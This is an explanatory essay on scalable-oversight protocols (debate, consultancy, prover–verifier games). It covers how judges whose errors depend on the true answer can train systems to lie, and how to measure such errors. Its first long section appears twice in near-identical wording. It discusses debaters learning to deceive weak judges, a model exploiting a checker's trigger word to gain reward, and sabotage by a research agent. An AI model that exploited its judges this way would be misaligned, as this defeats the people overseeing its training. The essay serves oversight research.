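# Measuring whether a judge's errors depend on which answer is true

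## What it means for a judge's errors to depend on the truth

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the answers it tries, so that high-scoring answers become more common. A program can check a sum, but nobody has a program that checks medical advice or a research plan, and the people who could check those by hand may know less than the system does. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback under these conditions scalable oversight. Debate, consultancy and prover–verifier games are three attempts to solve it. In each, a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads what a stronger system has written and gives a verdict. How much the judge's mistakes damage training depends on which cases it gets wrong, so two judges with the same overall accuracy can do very different amounts of damage.

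### Three protocols and the rewards they produce

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training game. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The agents may choose any answer, including the same one. Later experimenters often changed this rule. For instance, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigned each debater an answer to defend. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

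In consultancy, one system argues for one answer, which may be true or false, and no opponent argues back. The judge has to find any flaws in the argument without help, so consultancy is a natural comparison for measuring what a second debater adds.

In a prover–verifier game, the judge is called the verifier, and it learns too. A prover writes solutions or proofs, and the verifier learns to accept only the correct ones. This requires both completeness (accepting correct proofs) and soundness (rejecting convincing false ones).

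The judge's verdict determines the reward. Debate is zero-sum, so the winner might get +1 and the loser -1. A consultant or a prover earns its reward when the judge accepts the answer. Collecting millions of verdicts from people would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a model will tend to average out a person's occasional slips, but it will copy the mistakes that the person makes every time.

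### Three senses of dependence

To identify a judge's errors, an experimenter needs ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when the judge is scored. The experimenter knows this answer and the judge does not. A judge's errors are truth-dependent when their rate changes with which answer is correct, or with the kind of question the truth concerns. This definition covers three different cases.

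A judge's errors can depend on the label. The judge may go wrong more often when the right verdict is "reject" than when it is "accept", or more often when option B is true than when option A is. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Model judges seem to lean towards accepting. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, found that 60 to 65% of the errors of its three best judges were false acceptances. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 experimental cells. With one-sided advocacy, the judge in that study tended to accept a plausible story. With no advocacy, it tried to work out the answer itself and sometimes arrived at a wrong rule that made it reject the correct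 answer.

These figures are suggestive, but they are shares of errors, which depend on the base rate as well as on the judge's error rates. The base rate is the proportion of cases in which the proposed answer is correct. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and 70% of the answers put to it are wrong, then 70% of its errors will be false acceptances.

Errors can also be concentrated on certain questions, where judges give the same wrong verdict each time the question is asked. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story, with one model accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Among the 242 judges whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% on the easiest of the four stories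 and 29% on the hardest. Guessing between the two suspects would give 50%, so the debates about the hardest story tended to lead judges to the wrong one.

The same study shows how these senses can be confused. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like dependence on the label, but some of the gap may come from differences between the stories, because the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two.

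In the remaining sense, errors depend on the truth because some feature of an argument may help the false side persuade the judge more than it helps the true side. A judge can be susceptible to rhetoric without making this kind of error. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon or extra words, using fallacies, or anchoring readers to the opening facts. They sometimes rewrote the speeches of the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes those of the other side. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the trick (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). That is bad for accuracy, but the analysis estimates a single shift for both cases. A trick that helps honest and dishonest debaters equally produces a truth-independent error, and both debaters would learn to use it in training.

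An obfuscated argument, a known problem in debate research, contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. An honest debater with a sound case does not need to use one.

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a judge's errors became much rarer but also far less random, and more dependent on the question. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered fairly evenly over the digits. Then two players, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attribute this to the rules, which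 let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### Two judges who are both 80% accurate

Judge 1 has a 20% chance of error on every verdict, regardless of the question or which side is telling the truth. Judge 2 is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Each will get about 800 verdicts right on a thousand questions.

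Now take five independent verdicts on each question and go with the majority. For judge 1 the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

Judge 2 gives the same verdict five times, so the majority's accuracy stays at 80%. Using five different people doesn't help if they all share the misconception. On a question like Liu and colleagues' hardest story, voting lowers accuracy. If every reader has a 29% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only about 15% of the time.

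Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The remedy works to the extent that judges hold different beliefs, and real panels probably fall somewhere between sharing all their beliefs and sharing none. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three model judges compared pairs of AI responses that a human user had already voted on. All three disagreed with the human on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Part of that excess may come from the human votes, because each comparison had only one user's vote, and every competent judge would disagree with an eccentric one. For that reason, the paper does not call the result common judge error.

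### What each judge teaches

Suppose a debater gets a reward of +1 for winning and -1 for losing, and the judge errs at random with probability *e*. An honest debater facing a liar wins with probability 1 - *e*, so the expected reward is (1 - *e*) - *e* = 1 - 2*e*. This is 0.6 when *e* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *e* is 0.45, and it is negative only when *e* is above 0.5. If both debaters are honest, each has an expected reward of zero, and one who switches to lying has an expected reward of -(1 - 2*e*). So when *e* is below 0.5, random errors reduce the advantage of honesty, but honesty still has the higher expected reward on every question.

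Judge 2 pays the honest side the same average, and the average conceals two opposite lessons.

| Judge and questions | Honest side wins against a liar | Honest side's average reward | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, every question | 80% | +0.6 | 94% |
| Judge 2, the 80% it gets right | 100% | +1 | 100% |
| Judge 2, the 20% it gets wrong | 0% | -1 | 0% |
| Judge 2, all questions | 80% | +0.6 | 80% |

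Judge 2 always rewards dishonesty on its bad questions, so more training only reinforces it. In the ideal limit, debaters trained against judge 1 are honest on every question, while those trained against judge 2 are honest on 80% of questions and lie on the rest.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a version of this for a single system whose solutions a checker accepts or rejects, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Let *p* be the probability that the system gives a wrong solution to some prompt, and let *J* be the rate at which the checker accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Under a common training algorithm they derive

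$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) the spread of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. With equal random error in both directions *J* is 1 - 2*e*, the same margin as in the debate. When *J* is positive, wrong solutions die out, more slowly if the checker is noisy. When it is negative they take over. The researchers then flipped rewards at random while training a small model to write Python, and found the predicted boundary at *J* = 0. Applied to judge 2, the equation gives *J* = 1 on the good questions and *J* = -1 on the bad ones.

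Unequal error rates do not by themselves reverse what training teaches. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones still has a positive *J* of 0.35. But a judge that accepts everything has *J* = 0, so training against it has no direction, even though the judge is 80% accurate when 80% of the proposed answers are correct. It is less clear whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same *J*. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) interpret the experiments of Rad and colleagues as showing that they do. At *J* = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with mostly false acceptances and 16.0 with mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A similar sweep in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), mostly from a single random seed, did not establish that either kind of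 error is generally more harmful.

The contrast between the judges is less neat in practice, for two reasons. Gupta and Joshi report that random error lowers final accuracy as well as speed when the training budget is fixed, and that in one study flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points. More importantly, the equation treats each prompt separately, while a real network learns all of them with the same parameters, and what it learns on the good questions carries over to the bad ones. In one experiment they review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which is judge 2 with twice as many bad questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

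I think judge 2 is most dangerous when its bad questions have something recognisable in common, because the system can then learn to lie only on those.

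## What it means for a judge's errors to depend on the truth

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the answers it tries, so that high-scoring answers become more common. A program can check a sum, but nobody has a program that checks medical advice or a research plan, and the people who could check those by hand may know less than the system does. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback under such conditions scalable oversight. Debate, consultancy and prover–verifier games are three attempts to solve it. In each, a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads what a stronger system has written and gives a verdict. The damage a judge's mistakes do in training depends on which answers the judge gets wrong, so two judges with the same overall accuracy can do very different amounts of damage.

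### Three protocols and the rewards they produce

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a training game. Two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The agents may choose any answer, including the same one. Some later experiments changed this rule. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, assigned each debater an answer to defend. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

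In consultancy, one system argues for an answer that may be true or false, and no opponent argues back. The judge has to find the flaws in its argument without help, so consultancy is a natural comparison for measuring what a second debater adds.

In a prover–verifier game, the judge is called the verifier, and it learns too. A prover writes solutions or proofs, and the verifier learns to accept only the correct ones. This requires both completeness (accepting correct proofs) and soundness (rejecting convincing false ones).

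The judge's verdict determines the reward. Debate is zero-sum, so the winner might get +1 and the loser -1. A consultant or a prover is rewarded when the judge accepts the answer. Human time is too expensive for millions of verdicts, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a model will tend to average out a person's occasional slips, but it will copy the mistakes that the person makes every time.

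### Three senses of dependence

To study a judge's errors, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct when scoring the judge. The experimenter knows this answer and the judge does not. The judge's errors are truth-dependent when their rate changes with which answer is correct or with the kind of question.

A judge's errors can depend on the label. The judge may go wrong more often when the right verdict is "reject" than when it is "accept", or more often when option B is true than when option A is. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Model judges seem to lean towards accepting. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors were false acceptances. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges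 Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 experimental cells. The judge in that study tended to accept a plausible story when it heard one-sided advocacy. When it heard no advocacy, it tried to work out the answer itself and sometimes arrived at a wrong rule that made it reject the right answer.

These figures are suggestive, but they are shares of errors, not error rates. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, 70% of its errors will still be false acceptances when 70% of the answers it judges are wrong. The calculation therefore has to include the base rate, the share of cases in which the proposed answer is correct.

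Errors can also depend on the question, with mistakes concentrated on certain questions and judges giving the same wrong verdict each time they are asked. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Among the 242 judges whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% on the easiest of the four stories and 29% on the hardest. Guessing between two suspects gives 50%, so the debates about the hardest story led most of these judges to the wrong person.

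The same study shows how easy it is to confuse these senses. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap looks like dependence on the label, but some of it may come from differences between the stories, because the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two.

In the remaining sense, a judge's errors depend on the truth because some feature of an argument helps the false side more than the true side. A judge can be susceptible to rhetoric without this being the case. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using jargon, extra words, fallacies, or anchoring to the opening facts. They did this sometimes for the debater accusing the culprit and sometimes for the opponent. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the trick (95% interval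 2.9 to 14.2). This is bad for accuracy, but the analysis estimates a single shift for both cases, so it can't show whether the tricks help the false side more. A trick that helps honest and dishonest debaters equally produces truth-independent error, and trained debaters on both sides would learn to use it.

Obfuscated arguments, a known problem in debate research, contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. An honest debater with a sound case doesn't need such an argument.

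In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a judge's errors became much rarer but depended far more on the question. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread roughly at random across the digits. Then two players, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attribute this to the rules, which let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

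### Two judges who are both 80% accurate

Judge 1 has a 20% chance of error on every verdict, regardless of the question or which side is telling the truth. Judge 2 is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Each will get about 800 out of 1,000 questions right.

Now take five independent verdicts on each question and go with the majority. For judge 1 the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

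$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

Judge 2 gives the same verdict five times, and the majority stays at 80%. Using five different people doesn't help if they all share the misconception. Voting lowers accuracy on a question like Liu and colleagues' hardest story. If every reader has a 29% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only about 15% of the time.

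Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The remedy works to the extent that different judges hold different beliefs, and judges on real panels probably share some beliefs but not all. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three model judges compared pairs of AI responses that a human user had already voted on. All three disagreed with the human on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Part of that excess may come from the reference, which was a single user's vote, because an unusual vote makes every competent judge count as wrong at once. The researchers therefore decline to call the result common judge error.

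### What each judge teaches

Suppose a debater's reward is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and the judge errs at random with probability *e*. An honest debater facing a liar wins with probability 1 - *e*, so the expected reward is (1 - *e*) - *e* = 1 - 2*e*. That is 0.6 when *e* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *e* is 0.45. If both debaters are honest, each has an expected reward of zero, and a debater who switches to lying has an expected reward of -(1 - 2*e*). Random errors therefore shrink the advantage of honesty, but honesty still has the higher expected reward on every question as long as *e* is below one half.

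Judge 2 pays the honest side the same average, but the average mixes two opposite lessons.

| Judge and questions | Honest side beats a liar | Honest side's average reward | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, every question | 80% | +0.6 | 94% |
| Judge 2, the 80% it gets right | 100% | +1 | 100% |
| Judge 2, the 20% it gets wrong | 0% | -1 | 0% |
| Judge 2, all questions | 80% | +0.6 | 80% |

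Judge 2 always rewards dishonesty on its bad questions, and no amount of extra training makes debaters honest on them. In the ideal limit, debaters trained against judge 1 are honest on every question, while those trained against judge 2 are honest on 80% of questions and lie on the rest.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a version of this for a single system whose solutions a checker accepts or rejects, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Let *p* be the probability that the system gives a wrong solution to some prompt, and let *J* be the rate at which the checker accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Under a common training algorithm they derive

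$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) the spread of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. With equal random error in both directions *J* is 1 - 2*e*, the same margin as in the debate. When *J* is positive, wrong solutions die out, more slowly if the checker is noisy. When it is negative they take over. The researchers then flipped rewards at random while training a small model to write Python, and found the predicted boundary at *J* = 0. For judge 2, the equation has *J* = 1 on the good questions and *J* = -1 on the bad ones.

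Under the formula, unequal error rates on correct and wrong answers do not by themselves reverse the direction of training. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones still has *J* = 0.35. But a judge that accepts everything has a *J* of zero, so it gives training no direction, even though it is 80% accurate when 80% of the proposed answers are correct. It is less clear whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same *J*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that they do in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, based on experiments by Rad and colleagues. At *J* = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with mostly false acceptances and 16.0 with mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A similar sweep in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), run almost entirely on a single random seed,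 did not establish that either kind of error is generally worse.

The contrast between the two judges is a little too neat, though. Random error has a price in practice: Gupta and Joshi report that it lowers final accuracy as well as speed when the training budget is fixed, and that in one study flipping 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points. More importantly, the equation treats each prompt separately, while a real network learns all of them with the same parameters, so what it learns on the good questions carries over to the bad ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which is roughly judge 2 with twice as many bad questions. A Qwen model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. (A Llama model collapsed at 30%.)

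So judge 2 is probably most dangerous when its bad questions, or the arguments that win on them, have something recognisable in common. Another experiment in the survey also suggests this. The experimenters trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct first attempts fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model never learned to exploit it. The experiment had no opponent to point out the trick, so a debate might do better.

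### The judge in the theory of debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debates in which an unbiased judge can still fail honest debaters. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, each argument reveals one of them, and the judge hears at most *N* arguments from each side. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what it hears. They prove that truth wins if the question depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can then reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

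One hard case is a question of the form "are all of these features equal to 1?" Suppose there are ten features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater gets five arguments. If the true answer is yes, the honest debater reveals five 1s while the liar talks about irrelevant features. The judge correctly gives the other five a 1 in 32 chance of all being 1, and sides with "no". If the true answer is no, the honest debater reveals a single 0 and wins. The judge therefore errs only when the true answer is yes. These errors barely lower the judge's average accuracy, because all ten features equal 1 in only one world out of 1,024.

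That rarity depends on the judge having accurate beliefs about the world. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey remark that these worst cases might become the norm with a biased judge, and they suggest modelling one as a judge whose prior beliefs differ from the real distribution. They leave this to future work and prove nothing about it, but the example illustrates the problem. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability 99%, but the judge still believes the probability is 50%. The true answer is then yes about 90% of the time, and honest debaters lose every debate where it is yes.

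*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate will not sabotage its company's work. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.) One of its key explicit assumptions is good human input, meaning that the people who judge the debates, or the model that imitates them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues write that random errors should average out over training, leaving only systematic error as a concern. They want one bound on the humans' systematic error relative to the truth and another on the model's systematic error relative to the humans.

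I find the way this premise interacts with the rest of the sketch the most important part of it.

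## Preparing cases with known answers

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a bound on the judge's systematic error, and an experimenter can estimate that error only on questions with known answers. A poorly built set of questions can hide an error that depends on which answer is true, or make an even-handed judge appear to have one.

### Balancing the truth

A usable set of cases needs a trustworthy answer key. It also needs sessions in which somebody argues for the false answer, because a judge who hears only honest advocates has no chance to accept a lie. The true answer should come first in about half of the cases and carry each option label in about half. The same balance should hold within each question, which it did not in Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

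Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had language models judge debates and consultancies on nine sets of questions. According to a footnote, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first in an earlier debate experiment when they showed each debate in only one order. A judge that guesses, and picks the first option 60% of the time, would score 60% if the correct answer always came first and 40% if it always came second. Kenton and colleagues randomised the position instead. Their judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other protocols, but running every question in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so they concluded that randomising is enough. That is true for measuring average accuracy, but it takes both orders to measure swap consistency, the share of cases in which the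 judge favours the same answer after the two sides change places.

Judges' prior beliefs can also be unbalanced. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of a model argued each pair, and swapping the order of the arguments turned 100 debates into 200. About half of the judges began with the correct general view of the topic and half with the wrong one. Without that balance, a judge who already knew the answer would look like one the debate had persuaded.

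### Wrong labels

Let *e* be the judge's true error rate on questions with two options, and let *d* be the share of questions on which the answer key is wrong. The experimenter records an error when the judge is wrong and the key is right, and also when the judge is right and the key is wrong. (When both are wrong they agree, and the mistake counts as a success.) If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key, the measured rate is

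$$m = e(1-d) + (1-e)d = d + e(1-2d)$$

If a judge's true error rate *e* is 10%, the share of wrong labels *d* is 7.5%, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is 9.25% + 6.75% = 16%. A judge who never erred would still show an error rate of 7.5%. Measured differences between error rates also shrink to 85% of their true size.

The 7.5% figure comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in which people judged debates about short stories they had not read. The researchers took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept only those that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. Some bad questions still got through. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated the official answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). Ten percent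 of the ratings were a 3, meaning arguable, and another 3% were a 1 or a 2. If the answers rated 1 or 2 and half of the arguable ones are wrong, about 8% of the labels are wrong. The researchers put the highest accuracy a judge could reach at about 92.5%, presumably working from unrounded shares.

The judges in the human debates were right 84% of the time, so their measured error rate was 16%, which the formula would reduce to 10%. That reduction is probably too large. The researchers had asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a judge could match a wrong label, and they acknowledge that the real ceiling on accuracy may be higher. If 7.5% of the labels in the 154 debates were wrong and the judges had aimed only for the true answer, about ten correct verdicts would have counted as errors. When the researchers reviewed the mistaken verdicts by hand,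 they attributed 13% of them, about three, to a bad question. That category covered false presuppositions and plainly wrong answers, so it may have missed some arguable ones. The true error rate is probably between 10% and 16%.

Wrong labels do more damage when they fall mainly on one class. Suppose a strong model writes a correct program for 90% of tasks, and the automatic tests used as ground truth catch every faulty program but also fail one correct program in ten. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests fail 190, of which 100 are faulty and 90 are correct. A perfect judge accepts those 90. The experimenter then measures a false acceptance rate of 90/190, or 47%, and a false rejection rate of zero, and concludes that the judge is badly biased towards accepting. A stronger model makes this worse because a smaller share of the failed programs is faulty.

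Something like this may have happened on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports an earlier measurement there, in which the false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the proposed answer. It traces the difference to faulty specifications and tests, and its audit flagged 57% of the tasks. One specification asks for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January makes ten days, but the test expects nine. Another test requires three files with the same name in the same folder, which no file system allows. If debate makes a judge better at recognising correct programs, the judge will also accept more of the correct programs that such tests fail, and these will be counted as false acceptances. The audit also flagged 243 cases of tests so weak that trivial programs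 pass. When the judge rightly rejects one of those programs, it is counted as a false rejection. Language models did most of the auditing, so the 57% is an estimate, although the audit independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly.

Having someone re-examine a random sample of labels from each class lets experimenters check, without much work, whether labeling errors are more common in one class. A single error rate for the whole set would not show the difference.

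### Assigned and chosen positions

In most experiments, researchers assign the answer each system must defend. In real use, a person usually hears one model defend an answer it picked itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this arrangement has the structure of consultancy. Kenton and colleagues call the version in which the model chooses its answer open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies human overseers, uses only this version.

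Letting a strong model choose its answer yields few wrong answers, because it mostly chooses correctly. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the model's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Each task had 128 questions, so 88% accuracy leaves about 15 wrong answers. If the judge accepts half of those, the 95% margin of error on the acceptance rate is roughly 25 percentage points either way.

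*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows how misleading a judge's accuracy can be when the model chooses which answer to defend. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model said would therefore be over 90% accurate without any oversight, but would have a false acceptance rate of 100%.

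The few wrong answers that a model does choose are also unusual. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against a consultant who had chosen a wrong answer than against one who had been assigned it. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, comparing chosen true answers with chosen false ones partly compares easy questions with hard ones, and a judge may seem to favor false answers only because it does worse on hard questions. Assigning the same model to argue for both answers to every question removes this problem and gives equal numbers of true and false cases.

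But assigning a model the answer it must defend also has drawbacks. Developers train current models to be honest, and a model that argues badly for an answer it disbelieves will make the judge look better than it is. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges saw through GPT-4 more easily than they saw through human consultants when the consultant was lying. Carro and colleagues worried that two honest models would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to an assigned general stance throughout. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* objects that forcing a consultant to defend false answers makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline. In that study, the proposer writes its own solution and a critic decides whether to agree.

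An experimenter can study both assigned and freely chosen answers with the same set of runs. Kenton and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and separately recorded which answer the model gave when asked directly. They got their open consultancy results without generating new arguments, by selecting the runs in which the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. For training, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the reward an agent would get for arguing for the true answer minus the reward the same agent would get for arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer 80% after hearing a case for it, and in a separate session gives the false answer 60% after hearing a case for that, the difference in log scores is log 0.8 - log 0.6, or about 0.29. This calculation doesn't require any assumption about how often the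 model lies.

### How many cases

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 25% of false ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs, in each class, about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275+0.1875)}{0.01} \approx 250$$

cases, which makes 500 in all. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Wrong labels raise it further, because they shrink the measured gap.

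| True error rates in the two classes | Cases per class, perfect labels | Cases per class, 7.5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 35% | 70 | 110 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 | 400 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 | 1,500 |

Many debate studies are much smaller than this. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has 96 human consultancies, or about 48 in each class, which is enough to detect a difference between error rates of 15% and 40% but not a much smaller one. Letting models choose their positions makes the shortage worse. If they choose correctly 88% of the time, collecting 250 wrong answers takes more than 2,000 questions. The largest model in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* to attempt the 976 programming problems solved 73.7% of them alone, which would leave around 257 wrong answers. On the 120 logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, which would leave 45.

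Small samples also affect how to read a null result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit from debate on two pairs of models. The researchers calculated that they could reliably have detected only improvements larger than about 3 to 5 points in their main score, so they claim only that any benefit is smaller than that.

Before recruiting, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief, or 20 for each of the ten combinations. They recruited 507. The calculation applies only to that interaction. A comparison of two groups of 20 could reliably distinguish an error rate of 15% only from one above 50%.

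### Several verdicts on one question

The table assumes independent cases, and collecting several verdicts on each question breaks that assumption. Suppose five people judge each of 200 debates. If they all behave like judge 2, who is always wrong on certain questions, their 1,000 verdicts carry only as much information as 200. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (*k* - 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of verdicts per question and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same question. ρ is 0 for judge 1 and 1 for judge 2. With *k* = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 verdicts carry as much information as about 455 independent ones.

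Estimating ρ accurately is difficult, so it is usually simpler to resample by question:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Bring along every verdict on each drawn question, including those from the session that argued the opposite answer and from the swapped order.
3. Recompute the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the gap between them.
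4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* resamples tasks in this way 10,000 times. Resampling individual verdicts would make the confidence interval too narrow when judges tend to fail on the same questions, so a gap caused by a few bad questions could look general.

Judges can also introduce dependence, and so can the source of the questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* drew several questions from each story and sometimes ran several debates on one question. As a check, the paper compared the variance of verdicts within questions with the overall variance. If the question settled the outcome, as it does for judge 2, the variance within questions would be close to zero. It was 0.15 for human debates, compared with 0.13 overall. This is mildly reassuring, but there were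 only 1.45 debates per question on average. The paper also fitted a model that allowed judges to differ in skill. In that model, the advantage of debate over consultancy remained significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

Resampling by group tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one claim helps people with a related claim. They resampled by topic and got a 95% interval of 49% to 67% around an accuracy of 58%, but they had only ten topics.

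### Checkable questions and unclear ones

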